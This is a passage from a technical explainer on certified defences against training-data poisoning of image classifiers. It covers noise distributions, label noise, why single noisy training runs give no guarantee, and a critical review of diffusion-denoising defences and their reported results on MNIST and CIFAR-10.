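Sampling can enlarge the certified region because it shrinks the change that the noise has to hide. For RAB, that change is the combined change to all 260 poisoned training images, which has a norm of 16. A sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average. Together with the trigger in the test image, their combined change has a norm of only about 1.7.

### Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise

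Rose and Oprea compared Gaussian noise with uniform noise and with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. All three had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each pixel, and the models trained on samples of 100 MNIST images. The attacker did not change the labels or the test image.

Gaussian noise worked best overall. Uniform noise was competitive only when the change to each image was limited in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to its pixels) and fewer than about 1.2% of the images were poisoned.

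We can derive that figure for an L1 limit of 1, where the worst attack puts the whole change into one pixel. Uniform noise with this standard deviation has a range 1.73 wide, so the ranges before and after tampering overlap by 42%, and each poisoned image in a sample multiplies the overlap by 0.42. Averaged over all samples, the overlap falls to one half when 1.2% of the training images are poisoned, and beyond that even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. At 1%, uniform noise is still slightly better than Gaussian noise, requiring a vote share of 0.940 instead of 0.962.

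Laplace noise was competitive only against L1 attacks at high poisoning rates, and was marginally better than Gaussian noise at rates of 1.5% or more. Its results for L2 limits may understate its performance. No single attack is the worst for every divergence in this case, so Rose and Oprea base their calculations on a stronger attacker than the limit allows. For one MNIST image and a limit of 1, this attacker can change 28 pixels by 1 each, whereas the limit itself allows only one such change.

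### Noise on the labels as well

When the attacker can also relabel the poisoned images, the user has to add noise to the labels too. In Rose and Oprea's experiments, each label kept its value with probability 0.9.

Adding noise to the samples gives little extra protection. Suppose a sample contains one poisoned image, changed by a norm of 1, and the pixel noise has a σ of 0.5. If the attacker can't change the label, the vote among such samples can shift by at most 0.68. If the attacker can, the limit is 0.86 with two classes and 0.95 with ten. It is higher with ten because the noise produces any particular wrong label much less often. The certificate for plain bagging allows for a shift of 1, so with ten classes the noise lowers the limit by only a twentieth.

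The noise also does more harm with ten classes. Each MNIST model trained on 30 examples, about three per digit, and the noise mislabeled three of the 30 on average. Rose and Oprea found that combined noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class datasets, MNIST 1/7 and a pair of classes from CIFAR-10.

On MNIST 1/7, the improvement was considerable. With strong noise on pixels and labels, certificates held when up to 3.5% of the training images (455) were poisoned, each relabelled and changed by at most 1 in norm. Plain bagging with the same sample size of 30 images can never certify more than 2.3%, and would need samples of 19 or fewer to reach 3.5%.

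## What does a single noisy training run guarantee?

Training one model on noisy images guarantees nothing about tampered training data, although it resembles a procedure that does. Smoothing at test time requires the classifier to label many noisy copies of one test image. A network trained only on clean images does this badly, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, a step called Gaussian augmentation. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit on CIFAR-10 photographs of ships in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*. The average certified radius was close to zero with ordinary training and about 0.5 with Gaussian augmentation at a σ of 0.25.

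That radius bounds changes to the test image for one trained model. Suppose an attacker has taught the model to label any 1 with a bright corner pixel as a 7. The test-time certificate may then prove that the model would still answer 7 if the other pixels changed slightly, but it can't show what the model would have answered if it had been trained on untampered data.

### One run is one vote

The proof for tampered training data depends on how often a label wins across many noisy copies of the training set, and a single run supplies one vote. At 99.9% confidence, one vote shows only that the label's true share is above 0.001. At least ten models must agree before this lower bound passes one half, and with ten it is 0.501. With a σ of 0.5, the certified radius from those ten models would be about 0.0015, less than half a brightness step in one pixel of one training image.

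Repeating a training run with Gaussian augmentation thousands of times would not give the usual certificate either. RAB draws the noise once for each model and then trains on the result. Augmentation usually adds fresh noise to each image on every pass, so 100 passes use 100 noisy versions of it. The attacker's change is present in all of them, which makes its total L2 norm √100 = 10 times larger. The Gaussian proof can therefore certify only a tenth of the usual radius for the original images.

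A single training run can be certified if the proof tracks the training process, as in the method of Sosnin and colleagues, but that guarantee does not depend on noise.

### Poisoning models that were trained on noise

Noisy training does stop some attacks, which may be why people credit it with more protection than can be proved. Mehra and colleagues first tested data poisoned to attack ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the targeted class from 92.7% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, that accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

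They then designed poisoned data to shrink the certified radius of noise-trained models at test time. The attacker altered only training images of one class, the digit 8 on MNIST and ships on CIFAR-10, and left their labels alone. No pixel value could change by more than 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10, about 25 and 8 brightness steps. Such attacks, with faint changes and labels that look correct, are called clean-label attacks.

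The victims trained from scratch with Gaussian augmentation, MACER (which directly maximises the certified radius during training) or SmoothAdv (which trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier). The table gives the average certified radius on clean test images of the targeted class, before and after poisoning. Misclassified images count as zero.

| Targeted class | σ | Gaussian augmentation | MACER | SmoothAdv |
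|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.25 | 0.90 → 0.33 (−64%) | 0.92 → 0.43 (−53%) | 0.90 → 0.67 (−25%) |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.5 | 1.48 → 0.73 (−51%) | 1.48 → 0.69 (−54%) | 1.41 → 1.04 (−26%) |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.75 | 1.55 → 0.70 (−55%) | 1.35 → 1.01 (−25%) | 1.26 → 0.92 (−27%) |
| CIFAR-10, ships | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.06 (−89%) | 0.59 → 0.38 (−36%) | 0.50 → 0.27 (−46%) |
| CIFAR-10, ships | 0.5 | 0.63 → 0.22 (−65%) | 0.76 → 0.52 (−31%) | 0.48 → 0.28 (−42%) |

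The worst case was Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 with a σ of 0.25, where the share of ship images that received both a correct label and a certificate of any size fell from 86% to 27%. As a control, the researchers faintly blended other images into the training images under the same pixel limit, which lowered the average radius by at most 18%. Poisoned data made for one training method also worked against the other two.

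Each test-time certificate still holds for the poisoned model, but the model itself is more fragile. With Gaussian augmentation and a σ of 0.25, poisoning reduced the average change needed to fool the smoothed classifier from 3.27 to 1.34 on MNIST and from 1.75 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

A vote over retrained models would not have covered this attack either. A change of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels in one MNIST image has an L2 norm of 2.8, more than twice the limit of 1.23 at RAB's MNIST setting.

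Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) extended this idea in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* by poisoning models so that they keep their certificates on ordinary test images but lose them when the attacker adds a trigger. A system that answers only with a certificate then has to hand most of its work to a fallback, perhaps a human operator. With 1% poisoned data, certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points, and existing backdoor defences had little or no effect. The experiments focused on certifiers that calculate bounds layer by layer, so the figure does not apply to randomized smoothing.

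### Adding noise and then removing it

Most users would rather not train on visibly noisy images. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step, to remove the noise before training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) had already denoised test images this way, using only pretrained models. The version for training data has four steps.

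1. Choose a σ and find the stage of the diffusion process at which images contain that much noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise of that strength to every training image.
3. Run the diffusion model once on each noisy image to estimate the clean one.
4. Train a classifier on the denoised images.

The noise is meant to hide the attacker's faint changes, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking image without them. There is no proof that this happens for any particular image, so a denoised image may still contain traces of the tampering.

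The certificate covers the final prediction, which is a vote among models trained by repeating all four steps with fresh noise each time. The paper suggests more than 1,000 repetitions. The Gaussian formula then gives a radius for the whole training set, as in RAB. Denoising doesn't invalidate the proof as long as the attacker had no influence on the diffusion model, because it happens after the noise is added and so counts as part of the base function.

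The two guarantees are therefore directly comparable. Unlike RAB's models, models trained on denoised images can label test images that have no added noise.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models for their certificates, which took 15 seconds per model, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. Accuracy ranged from 92% at the lowest noise to 58% at the highest. They report non-trivial certified accuracy, but even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models can't certify a radius larger than 3.2σ.

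The tested attacks were far larger. An attacker could shift every colour value in 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing one image to that limit gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.5, and changing all 500 gives a norm of 78. The largest σ in the main experiments was 1.0, which is too small to certify against changing even one image that much. Certifying against changes to all 500 would take a σ of at least 24.

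### The seven attacks

Hong and colleagues found that very few training runs, even a single one, were enough in practice to get most of the protection against actual attacks. Their experiments therefore don't depend on the vote, and measure how well denoising works against known attacks.

Seven clean-label attacks were tested on CIFAR-10. Two of them, both backdoors, succeeded at most 7% of the time without any defence. The table shows the other five, for an attacker who knows the victim's model and can change each image only within a limited L2 norm. The number in brackets is the model's accuracy on clean test images.

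| Training | Attack | Success without defence | Success at σ = 0.1 | Success at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Poison Frogs | 99% (93.6%) | 0% (93.3%) | 1% (91.8%) |
| Fine-tuned | Convex Polytope | 16.2% (93.7%) | 0% (93.2%) | 0% (91.7%) |
| Fine-tuned | Bullseye Polytope | 100% (93.5%) | 4% (93.3%) | 0% (92.6%) |
| From scratch | Witches' Brew | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) |
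| From scratch | Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) |

The defence works very well for fine-tuned networks and has almost no downside. Models trained from scratch are much harder to protect. At a σ of 0.1 the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence, and at 0.25 the models lost about 20 points of accuracy. The paper's summary reports that denoising cut attack success to between 0 and 16%, which leaves out several of these results. That range fits better when the limit applies to each pixel separately. The success rates of the two attacks on models trained from scratch then fell to 9% and 17% at a σ of 0.1.

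The summary also reports an accuracy loss of 0.5% in transfer learning "in the certified radius of 0.1", but in the results 0.1 is the noise level σ. A σ of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.1 only if the true label is proved to have 84% of the vote, and one training run isn't enough to prove that. Even a radius of 0.1 would cover a change of only about 25 brightness steps in one colour value of one training image. The small accuracy loss is real, but the training run that produced it came with no guarantee against these attacks.

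Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at a σ of 0.1. Someone who had tested the defence only on CIFAR-10 would not have expected this.

### Improving accuracy without losing the proof

One of the two ways Hong and colleagues tried to recover some accuracy was to train for ten passes on the received images, without noise, and then continue on the denoised ones. They argue that the certificate still holds because it doesn't depend on how a model is trained. This seems mistaken, because the first ten passes let the attacker's changes affect the weights without any noise to hide them. Two training sets that differ in one pixel could therefore lead to starting weights that are easy to tell apart. The gain was small anyway, at most 2.2 points.

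The other way, starting from a network trained on untampered ImageNet data, is sound. Under the Witches' Brew attack with the per-pixel limit, it raised accuracy at a σ of 0.25 from 71.9% to 79.0%.

The comparison with other certified defences is also uneven, because the results don't all come with certificates. *Run-Off Election* (2023) builds on the partition ensembles of Levine and Feizi and certifies predictions against inserted, deleted or modified training images. Against Witches' Brew, its 250 models reached 70.2% accuracy with certificates, and the attack succeeded 10% of the time. Denoising with a σ of 0.1 reached 86.5% accuracy and reduced attack success to 9%, but without a certificate for an attack of this size. FrieNDs, which claims no guarantee, had slightly higher accuracy than denoising and a slightly lower attack success rate.

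Hong and colleagues emphasise an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what attacks achieve. They write that a practical attacker can come within a few points of the certified worst case when a diffusion model protects test images, but that attacks using poisoned training data failed even at sizes where nothing could be certified. They conclude that either current attacks are weak or the certificate is loose. The arithmetic above suggests that the certificate is very small for this kind of attack, but current attacks may also be weak.

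### Where does the denoiser come from?

A diffusion model pretrained for CIFAR-10 has normally learned from the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but a defender with a suspicious dataset usually has no clean copy of it. *ECLIPSE* (Wang et al., 2024) raises this objection to existing diffusion defences against clean-label attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. Wang et al. instead train the diffusion model on a small number of clean images. Because Gaussian noise removes some kinds of poison less well than others, they add a second step to remove what remains. They report that the defence still worked against an attack they had designed to get around it.

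A denoiser can also hurt the classifier if it was trained on images unlike the ones it has to clean. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), which studies defences for test images, reports that a pretrained diffusion model tends to produce pictures like those it was trained on. Tests on the denoiser's own dataset don't reveal this problem, so the half-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 may be larger on other kinds of images.

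Hong and colleagues revised their paper in June 2025 under the title *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. The original abstract claimed a certificate for any p-norm, but the revised one claims it only for the L2 norm, which matches the proof. The 2024 version also mentioned a guarantee against changes of two brightness steps in every colour value, but with a σ of 0.25 and 10,000 models that all agree, the Gaussian certificate could cover such changes in at most three training images.
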